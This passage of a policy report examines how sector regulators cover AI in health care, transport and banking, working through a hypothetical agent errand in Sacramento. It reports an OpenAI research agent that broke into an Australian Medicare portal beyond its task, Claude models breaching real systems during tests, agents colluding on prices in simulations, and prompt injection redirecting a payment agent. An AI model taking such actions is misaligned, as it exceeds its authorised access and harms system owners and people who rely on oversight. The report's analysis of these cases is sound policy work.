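Kim considers reforming the device rules, treating medical AI as a drug, or creating a new FDA centre for it. Treating AI as a drug would require clinical trials, but the FDA probably could not make that change on its own. In 2021 a federal appeals court held, in a case about a liquid used in X-ray imaging, that the agency must regulate as a device anything that meets the definition of one. If the FDA decided that AI fell outside the definition, it might lose its authority over AI altogether. Congress has so far preferred small changes. In December 2022 it solved part of the problem that had ended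 Pre-Cert by letting the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so that a maker can update a model within agreed limits without a new application.

### Chatbots that answer patients

The Cures Act exemption does not cover advice to patients. The research training organisation CITI Program explains that software that supports decisions by patients or caregivers is generally still a device. A company that sold a chatbot to diagnose chest pain would therefore need the FDA's permission.

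Most people who ask a chatbot about chest pain use a general-purpose one. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, the day after the FDA issued its two guidance documents, and said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. Users can connect their medical records to the product, which OpenAI says is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA rejected that kind of disclaimer in its 2025 letter to WHOOP, and the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that reads a patient's test results and names a likely disease. But the FDA has since retreated from that reasoning, and its policy of leaving alone products that simply provide information weighs against applying it to such a chatbot.

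A device trial could require a test with real users, but no regulator requires one for a general chatbot. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found some evidence of what this leaves untested. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name a likely condition and decide where to seek care. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever method they liked. Users left out important details and often did not pick the right suggestion from the model's answer. The models dated from 2024 and current ones are much better, so the percentages are out of date, but the method is still useful because a test of the model alone would have missed the problem.

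Some states have acted on mental health, where several families have blamed chatbots for suicides. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Like the early texting laws for drivers, such a ban is binding and quick to pass, but it is hard to apply to a product that people use for many other things.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than the FDA in loosening its rules, by letting AI prescribe. A 2024 state law allows its AI office to temporarily suspend particular rules for a company. In January 2026 a company called Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A second pilot, run by Nolla Health, began on October 5 and covers new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review describes its safeguards in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*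 (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The staged review is an improvement on the DEA's pandemic waiver, but 100 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous choice for one patient in 500, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no such choice among the first 100 patients and a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 500. That risk is tolerable for acne creams but would not be for blood thinners, so a state that copied these stages for stronger drugs would need to lengthen them.

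Utah can suspend only its own rules. An AI that chooses a drug without a clinician making the decision does not meet the Cures Act's third criterion, so the FDA could still claim authority over it. Doctors have long practised under state law while using products the FDA regulates, but an AI that prescribes is arguably both doctor and product.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve a driverless car before it goes on the road. In June 2021, eight months after Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, NHTSA ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes in which an automated system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds. The order covers both driverless cars and driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need a person to supervise them. NHTSA relied on its existing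 power to demand information about possible defects, so it did not need a lengthy rulemaking, and companies that fail to report face civil penalties.

The agency loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report driverless crashes that cause no injury and less than $1,000 of damage, or driver assistance crashes in which the only serious result is a towed car. The longer deadline does little harm to the statistics. Dropping the tow-away crashes loses more data, because there were many of them and far more cars have driver assistance than are driverless. In December 2024, Reuters had reported that the incoming president's transition team wanted to scrap the order. Tesla disliked the order, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was one of the president's closest allies. The order survived, so if this was regulatory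 capture, it was weak.

The case of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, shows how reports and permits can work together. In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits within 22 days of the crash, partly for withholding information. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business. By contrast, Uber had kept operating in California ten years earlier while it disputed its duty to report.

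### What the crash data have shown

The reports omit each company's mileage, so readers cannot calculate crash rates from them. Waymo publishes its mileage. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims.

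These differences are too large to be explained by ordinary errors in the comparison, although Waymo chose the methods. They do not show whether its cars cause fewer deaths, because at the US rate of about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death in 56.7 million miles. The results also do not cover other companies. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who was at fault. The order permits such requests, a mistake similar to the one California made with ride-hailing reports in 2013.

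Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used footage from cameras on its buses to count about 20 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The district recorded further violations after Waymo attempted a fix, and Waymo recalled its software that December.

### State permits and Britain's Act

The states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires one permit from its motor vehicle department and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Texas let companies operate without a state permit until it passed a law in 2025 requiring one. Traffic law also had to change, because police had always ticketed the driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of the violation.

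Britain wrote a single national law before self-driving cars arrived. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone may use it that way. The government's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is in control. Companies must give regulators safety information, and withholding it or giving false information can be a crime.

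British local authorities have more power than Californian cities, because the government needs the consent of the local taxi licensing body before it permits a driverless service that resembles a taxi. This thoroughness takes time. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, more than three years after the Act, although in 2025 it decided to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026. British regulators therefore had far less local experience to learn from than Californian ones when they began drafting the details.

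### American banks and the missing request

Banks have long used statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to test a model before using it, have independent experts challenge it, and compare its predictions with what happened. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers credit-scoring models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, such as an agent that can move a customer's money, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

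The guidance is weak by design, even for the models it covers. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Older duties still apply. A lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, whether a clerk or an AI made the decision. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks' duty to manage risk still applies too. That is correct, but it leaves open how much testing of an agent is enough.

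The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin alongside the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026). It said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Nearly eight months later, the request had apparently not appeared. A joint request would normally appear in both OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which run to December 2, and its *2026 News Releases* (2026), which run to December 4, but neither lists one. Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier request from five of the agencies in March 2021, but that was before ChatGPT, so the answers are of little use for AI agents.

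### A framework for examiners

On November 4, the OCC filled part of the gap on its own by giving its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", a recent executive order's name for AI (OCC 2026). The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Its central idea is that controls should depend on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

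An examiner reviewing an agent that pays a bank's suppliers might ask which accounts it can reach, when a person must approve a payment, and how staff would stop it. The framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches and can intervene. Watching is cheaper, but it works only if the person can react before the money has gone.

These are sensible questions, and the OCC expects to update them regularly. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the document creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The document also covers only the OCC's own examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group had published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook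 for inspecting AI* (2026).

Examiners may learn a lot by questioning banks in private. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that three American regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese models and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions resemble the threats that Wu recommends, but such threats work because the regulator can follow them with harsher action. The agencies have recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked them to reverse this because of AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

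Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for restoring services after an AI-related failure or attack. In the United States, the OCC rescinded its recovery planning guidelines for large banks in March 2026. Those guidelines covered severe stress of any kind, so the decision was not a judgment on AI, but it leaves one fewer standard to build on. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have asked Congress to do more about AI in finance.

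### Britain's Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, has also declined to write rules for AI. It says that existing duties already apply and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Those duties differ from the American ones. Since July 2023 the FCA's binding Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If a bank's chatbot steered people into unsuitable loans, the FCA would not need to show that the chatbot had made a "recommendation", the term that limited the SEC's power over Robinhood. A separate regime makes named senior managers answerable for their part of the business.

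In a January 2026 report, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how the consumer rules apply to AI and how well a senior manager must understand an AI system to be answerable for it. It also wanted the regulators to run stress tests based on AI failures. It complained that the government had not yet used a power, in force since January 2025, to bring important technology suppliers under financial supervision.

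The FCA is right that a duty about outcomes stays useful longer than a rule about a particular technology. The SEC struggled even to define what its withdrawn analytics proposal covered. But the FCA can keep its outcome-based duty and still give the guidance the committee requested. Managers who face personal penalties need to know whether a supplier's test results are enough, and if the FCA doesn't explain this in advance, they will learn it from the first enforcement case. The FCA has begun supervised trials of AI products with real customers, which could provide worked examples. The complaint about suppliers is the most serious, because many firms may depend on the same few AI models, and no duty on an individual bank can address a fault that affects all of them at once.

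### Earlier reports, familiar gaps

The clearest change from the earlier cases is in transport. NHTSA was collecting crash reports when driverless taxis served only parts of one metropolitan area, so by the first measure its binding rule preceded mass use. Regulators have also become more willing to grant permission in stages, as Utah and Britain have done. Wansley's main worry was that the industry would grow too large to restrain, and both methods give a regulator evidence before that happens.

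The FDA and the banking agencies still rely on nonbinding documents, and a company's own description of a chatbot still largely determines whether medical device law applies. Most duties also still fall on the deployer, the firm that uses an AI system with customers, rather than on the developer that built the model. A bank may therefore have to answer for a model it cannot inspect. Driverless cars mostly avoid this problem because companies such as Waymo both build the system and run the service.

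Requirements to report problems early have not spread evenly either. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours, but that rule may not cover an AI agent sending money to the wrong people through a working system. Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. Makers of products outside the definition of a device have no such duty, and the FDA generally does not enforce it for products under enforcement discretion. By exempting more software from clearance, the agency is also giving up many of the reports that would show whether the exemption was safe.

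## One AI agent followed across several regulators

In a few minutes, a personal AI agent can run an errand that involves health care, transport and finance. Suppose a woman in Sacramento is running out of a common blood pressure drug. She pays a startup for an agent that runs on a large developer's model, and she has connected it to her clinic's patient portal, a ride-hailing app and her bank account. She asks it to renew her prescription and get her to her next check-up. The agent reads her medical records, requests a repeat prescription from the clinic, books rides to and from the check-up, and pays the fares from her account.

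Each step falls under rules that predate the agent.

| Step | Regulator | Trigger | Who owes the duty | Records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading her records | HHS for the clinic, the FTC for the startup | Being a health care provider; holding a personal health record | The clinic must give her the record; the startup must report unauthorised sharing | The clinic's log of who opened the file | Complaint to either agency, but no right to sue under their rules |
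| Repeat prescription | State medical and pharmacy boards | Prescribing and dispensing | The doctor and the pharmacy | Her chart and the pharmacy's prescription file | Professional discipline; a malpractice claim |
| Ride | California Public Utilities Commission | A prearranged ride for money | The ride-hailing company | Trip data, which the company reports every year | The company's insurance, if there is a crash |
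| Payment | The CFPB and the bank's own supervisor | An electronic transfer from a consumer's account | Her bank | Her statements and the bank's transaction records | A refund, if the transfer was unauthorised |

The startup owes a duty in only one row of the table, and the model's developer owes none, much as phone makers stayed outside the rules for vehicles. The FDA is also missing from the table. It would have authority if the startup intended the agent to choose doses, because software that advises patients on treatment is generally a medical device. But the startup sells a personal assistant that fills in forms, and copying a dose from a record into a form looks like clerical work.

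### An old treatment plan

Now suppose the agent makes one mistake at the first step by relying on an old plan that is still in the woman's file. In the autumn her doctor had cut her dose from 20 milligrams to 10 because she was having dizzy spells, and had moved her check-up from January 26 to January 12.

So it requests 20-milligram tablets. The doctor has several dozen renewal requests to review that evening and approves this one because 20 milligrams is an ordinary dose. The pharmacist has dispensed that strength to the woman before. She misses the check-up on January 12, when a nurse would have found that her blood pressure was too low. On January 26 a car takes her to a clinic that isn't expecting her. A few days later she faints at home and breaks her wrist.

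If each regulator looked into its own part of the errand, it would find roughly this:

- HHS would find that the clinic gave a patient's full record to an app she had chosen, as the law requires.
- The FTC would find that the startup used the record as she had asked. It might have a deception case if the startup had advertised that its agent never gets a dose wrong.
- The medical board would find a doctor who renewed a dose she had recently halved.
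- The pharmacy board would find a valid prescription, correctly filled.
- The Public Utilities Commission would find two safe trips.
- The CFPB would find two small payments that the customer's own agent had made.

Only the medical board would see anything wrong, and only if somebody complained. Even then, it would see one careless doctor. If the agent made the same mistake with 200 patients, each with a different doctor, the boards could treat it as 200 unrelated lapses. As with Synapse, no regulator is responsible for combining what the different regulators see. The agent's log might show the whole sequence, but none of the rules in the table requires the startup to keep such a log or show it to anyone.

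### The British regulators' retail assistant

The four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) worked through a similar case in March 2026. They are the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Their paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), describes a hypothetical large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, books deliveries, arranges returns and makes refunds up to a set limit. The assistant can read customers' purchase histories and works with couriers, payment processors and other AI agents that adjust prices.

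This assistant could concern all four regulators. The ICO might ask whether it decides who gets credit without meaningful human involvement. The FCA would be interested if the assistant recommended store credit or insurance, and the CMA if it affected customers' refunds or steered them away from rivals' offers. Ofcom could be involved if the assistant checked other shops' websites to compare prices, because it might then legally count as a search engine. If it did, the retailer would have to assess the risk that its customers would come across illegal content, such as fraud.

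The DRCF regulators agree that existing law applies to AI agents, and that a firm remains responsible for compliance when its agent acts autonomously. Their example supports both points, but it is an easier case than the Sacramento one because a single retailer runs both the shop and the assistant, which leaves little doubt about whom to pursue. The example also depends heavily on horizontal law. The ICO covers the whole economy and the CMA most of it, so they could act against a shop, a clinic or a taxi firm. The other two regulators, the FCA and Ofcom, would each have a role only if the assistant had certain features.

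The paper covers only risks that its authors are "mandated and best placed to address", and leaves out wider social and environmental concerns. That limit is sensible for bodies with legal remits, but it means the paper could not find a harm that falls outside all four remits. None of the four bodies licenses doctors, medicines or taxis, so half of the Sacramento errand would have been outside the paper's scope.

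Within those limits, the regulators describe well what went wrong in Sacramento. They warn that agents "bundle" actions, carrying out in quick succession what used to be separate interactions. Without an agent, the woman would probably have telephoned the clinic. A receptionist with the current plan on her screen would have told her the new date, and might have noticed the dose. The rules on prescriptions, rides and payments worked better because people made calls like this, though the rules don't mention them.

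The regulators recommend defining when an agent must stop and ask a person for approval, for example before it provides payment details. They also warn of "consent fatigue", in which people tire of such requests and approve them automatically. In Sacramento, a request to approve the payment would have done little to help even a careful user, because the screen would have shown a reasonable fare to the right clinic and no sign that the date came from an old plan. Asking her at the second step would have been more useful, with the requested dose displayed next to the dose on her current prescription.

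### Liability for an agent's payments

The two fares came to $64, and the woman asks her bank to refund them because she had no appointment that day. She would probably lose, because although Regulation E requires banks to refund unauthorised transfers, it generally excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer has given her card, code or other means of access. In an example from the official commentary on the rule, a customer lets a relative use her card and the relative spends more than they had agreed. The customer bears the full loss until she tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission.

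That is a fair rule for relatives, since the customer can judge whom to trust and the bank can't. It is harsher on a customer who uses an agent, because they have little way of knowing how often it makes mistakes. The wording also leaves a gap, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank would presumably argue that the customer gave access to the startup, which runs the agent. That seems the more natural reading, but the drafters did not have software like this in mind.

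She could still claim against the startup, whose agent made the mistake. She is unlikely to bother for $64, and the startup's terms of service may limit what it owes her. Britain's refund rule for payment fraud would not help either, because nobody defrauded her.

Fraud against the agent itself is a harder case. The DRCF paper describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The system follows them because it cannot reliably tell them apart from its user's instructions. Suppose the agent reads a web page containing such instructions and sends $1,000 to a thief.

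When a thief calls pretending to be from the bank, a refund depends on whether he or the customer made the transfer. Here it is unclear who did, since the thief never had her code and she never decided to pay him. A bank could argue that the agent made the transfer with access she had given it. She could reply that the thief was in control, so the transfer was his. Her argument is fairer, since she did nothing careless beyond using the agent, but the bank's fits the wording of the refund rule at least as well. Customers can't count on a refund until a regulator or court settles the question.

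### Five kinds of failure

The Sacramento error is one of several ways an agent could cause harm. The table gives an example of each and shows when existing rules would catch it.

| Risk | Example | When existing rules catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An error inside one sector | The agent requests ten times the normal dose | Usually before harm |
| An error carried from one sector to another | The old treatment plan | After harm, and only in part |
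| One model failing in many sectors at once | A software update makes a model misread dates | After harm, one sector at a time |
| Many agents interacting | Agents hold appointments that patients don't need | Mostly not at all, except in share trading |
| Conduct outside any regulated activity | An agent doing research breaks into a government website | Not at all, under sector rules |

Sector rules deal best with gross errors. If the agent had requested 200 milligrams, the pharmacy's software would probably have flagged the dose and the pharmacist would have called the doctor. This check works equally well whether a person or an AI made the mistake.

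The old plan got through because 20 milligrams was plausible. Errors that spread between sectors will often look plausible, because each sector's checks remove the ones that look absurd. Organisations responding to the DRCF regulators' call for views warned that such errors can cascade through connected systems and may be hard to trace. In this case, nobody could inspect the whole chain across the clinic, the ride-hailing company and the bank. A single company can limit this problem by controlling the whole chain. The insurer Allianz, for example, uses seven specialised agents to process one claim for spoiled food and can inspect all seven.

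A fault in a widely used model is hard to spot because its errors are spread across many firms. Suppose an update causes one date error in every 10,000 tasks, and the model handles 20 million tasks a week for 4,000 clinics, taxi firms and banks. It would make about 2,000 errors a week. If each firm had an equal share of the tasks, about 61% of firms would see no error in a given week and only 9% would see more than one. Most of the affected firms would reasonably treat their single error as a one-off.

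The developer could find the pattern if its customers reported their errors to it, but sector rules generally don't require them to. Financial regulators come closest to covering this risk because they have some power over banks' technology suppliers, but that doesn't help a clinic that uses the same model. The European Union places some duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, whichever industry uses the models.

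Agents can also cause harm together even when each one behaves acceptably. Suppose thousands of patients' agents each book two appointments and cancel one the day before. Every agent serves its user well and follows the clinic's cancellation policy, so a medical board has no reason to discipline anyone. But clinics end up with empty slots, and patients without agents wait longer.

Prices raise a similar problem. The DRCF paper cites research in which AI agents in simulated markets settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. It notes that these results come from controlled experiments, so they don't show that this is happening in real shops. If it did happen, competition law might not apply, because it generally requires some agreement or contact between firms, and agents could keep prices high merely by watching one another.

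Share trading is the main exception, because automated traders have interacted there for decades. Exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moves too far too fast, without having to establish which program caused the movement. Regulators introduced these pauses only after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

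The last kind of failure has already happened. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into an online statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (Some reports give the US date, June 18.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

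OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried to obtain unpublished data from another government body and failed. It then gained access to the Medicare service and retrieved public and non-public data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal |
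| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| September 15 | They confirm that the weakness is real |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |

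OpenAI told the agency 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. By comparison, a company must report a serious driverless crash to NHTSA within five days. The review commissioned by the Australian government, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, though good for malicious attacks, were not designed for an incident of this kind, and that officials were slow to consider its wider implications.

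The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data were aggregated and later became public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

Services Australia, the victim, confirmed the weakness and worked on fixing it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then published the review. No sectoral regulator had an obvious role. *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a July 2025 government review of health law, had given four examples of national frameworks that affect AI in Australian health care: privacy law, consumer law, therapeutic goods law, and the regulation of health practitioners. The agent was not treating anyone, OpenAI was not selling it as a medical device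 or to Australian consumers, and the agent apparently took no personal information. Its conduct met none of the usual triggers for health regulation, even though the breach was at a health agency.

Criminal law was the other possibility. In September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Several experts thought OpenAI should be charged, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). But hacking offences usually require that a person meant to gain access without permission, and OpenAI had only asked its agent to do research.

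On November 10 a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that his government announced plans that day for a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One suggestion was a new offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said no company should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

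These are mostly plans. The recommendations call for officials to consider a reporting duty but do not create one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). By November 20 the government had not changed the criminal law or set the size of any penalties.

The PM&C review mentions incidents outside Australia, comparable to this breach, that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

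In all these cases the developer was running its own model, and no customer was involved. This is especially difficult for sectoral regulators, because most of their powers depend on a product's intended use or on a transaction with the public. An agent under test may have neither, yet it can still reach a hospital's or a bank's computers.

### Whether liability is enough

Someone who trusts existing law could reply that the problem is less new than it seems, because every agent has a deployer who is liable for what it does. The harms also occur in places regulators already know, such as a clinic, a car or a bank account. A broken wrist is the same injury whether a doctor, a receptionist or an AI made the first mistake.

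Courts and legislatures have given this reply some support. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 stops companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

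The reply holds up fairly well in the case of the woman's wrist. She has a reasonable malpractice claim against the doctor, who approved a dose that contradicted her own notes. The most useful precaution would also be a medical rule, requiring doctors to compare each renewal with the latest plan. That check would have revealed the mistake, whoever made it. A general AI regulator would have been very unlikely to notice one wrong dose in Sacramento.

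But the doctor would then pay for an error that began with the startup, and the startup would have little reason to correct it. The doctor's insurer could seek a contribution from the startup if it suspected that the agent was at fault and could get the log. The clinic, the ride-hailing company and the bank did not deploy the agent. If the woman had assembled the agent herself from free software, she would arguably be the deployer and liable for her own injury.

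Liability also does little about small losses. If an agent wastes $64 for each of 10,000 customers, they lose $640,000 in total, but no customer loses enough to justify suing. A class action could combine the claims, unless the terms of service rule one out. Even a successful claim is worth little if the company has no money, as the suspended judgment against Aura showed. And when thousands of agents waste a clinic's appointments, it is hard to say which deployer should pay.

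The Medicare breach should have been a much easier case for liability. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it, so responsibility did not have to be traced through several firms, and the company could afford to pay. The portal belonged to a government with its own police and cybersecurity agencies. Five months later, that government was still considering whether it needed a new offence to cover what had happened.

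Services Australia also had to find out about the breach before it could hold anyone liable. The released documents give no sign that it had detected the intrusion itself. It learned of the breach because OpenAI searched its own records, decided to report what it found, and emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day.

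## Ways to cover what sector rules miss

Governments are trying four additions to sector rules that might catch failures like the Sacramento error and the Medicare breach. The table compares what each could do about the five agent risks and the gaps in the earlier cases.

| Addition | Power over companies | Agent risks it could reach | Earlier gap it might have closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination between regulators | None of its own | Errors carried between sectors | Synapse, if the regulators had pooled their records |
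| A horizontal law, such as the EU AI Act | Fines, inspections, withdrawal from sale | One model failing in many sectors; errors inside sectors the law treats as high-risk | The lack of any duty on phone makers, if a similar law had covered phones |
| Government access before release | Export controls, in the American version | Dangerous abilities such as hacking; some faults in shared models | Probably none |
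| Shared incident reports and liability | Penalties for silence; damages | All five, in part | Synapse, Done, ride-hailing |

### Regulators that coordinate

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which wrote the paper about the retail assistant, is the best-known attempt at coordination. The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded it in June 2020, and the FCA joined in April 2021. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022) define it as a voluntary body with no basis in statute. The four chief executives must all agree on its strategy and workplan, and their decisions cannot "direct or compel" any member. The forum cannot demand documents from companies or fine them, so it achieves something only when a member with legal powers wants to act.

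Its most concrete service has been advice. For a year from April 2024, a company with a question that concerned at least two of the regulators could ask all four at once and get a free, informal answer. Whittaker, in *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*, reports that 30 companies applied, of which nine received full answers and 11 received partial ones. Jones (2025), in *Regulation isn’t a roadblock*, quotes an applicant who said the advice had raised issues they hadn't known to ask about. This is useful because a startup building an agent to book rides may not realise that it is also handling health records. But the service reached only 20 companies, all volunteers, and its advice was not binding. The published results describe applicants' opinions of the service but don't measure whether it made their customers safer.

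The forum began a second round in October 2025, this time on AI agents. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the forum said agents were creating problems faster than existing oversight could deal with them. Two weeks earlier, it had said that existing law already applied to agents. Both statements can be true, because a law can cover a company's conduct without any regulator noticing the breach. *DRCF*, a note by the law firm Ashurst, gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming service. All four regulators could have a claim to the case and would have to decide which of them acted first.

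The American experience suggests that a forum would not be enough. Federal bank regulators have had a coordinating council since 1979, which helps them arrange joint examinations of banks' technology suppliers. Its members include the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, which between them supervised Synapse's four banks, yet nobody added up the balances across them. Coordination would have prevented the loss only if somebody had been responsible for asking all four banks for their records on the same day.

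The British government had planned to take on some of that responsibility itself. Its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left AI to existing regulators and gave them five principles to apply, such as safety and fairness. It also promised "central functions" within government to monitor risks across the economy and check for gaps in the regulators' work. The government expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but only once parliament had time.

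The central functions were the better half of the plan, because a team that saw reports from every sector might spot a link between 200 wrong doses that would be missed if each were handled as a separate medical complaint. But they needed information that the white paper gave them no power to demand. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared AI with medicines, finance and carbon emissions in the UK. It concluded that the central functions needed a statutory basis and proper funding, and that voluntary schemes were no substitute for a regulator with enforcement powers. This is an informed judgment based on literature reviews, interviews and workshops, not a measured effect. It fits the FDA's experience with Pre-Cert, which could not make its volunteers hand over data.

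Davies and Smakman also suggest an ombudsman for AI, who would take complaints from the public and pass them to the right regulator. This would help the woman in Sacramento more than a meeting of chief executives would, because she would not have to work out which of six agencies to write to, and the ombudsman could notice that several people had complained about the same agent. An ombudsman would do little about harms that nobody recognises as harms, such as the longer waits caused by other people's agents.

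### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the most ambitious AI law that applies across sectors. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan (European Commission's *AI Act*). Providers must make clear to users that a chatbot is a machine. A separate chapter covers developers of general-purpose models.

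In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates, and a note by the law firm Cooley lists the dates that did not change.

| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Most bans | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
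| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay happened mainly because companies had no technical standards to comply with. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they bought time without fixing the rules. The high-risk duties will now take effect five years after ChatGPT's release, which is slower than most of the seven cases, while the duties on model developers took less than three years.

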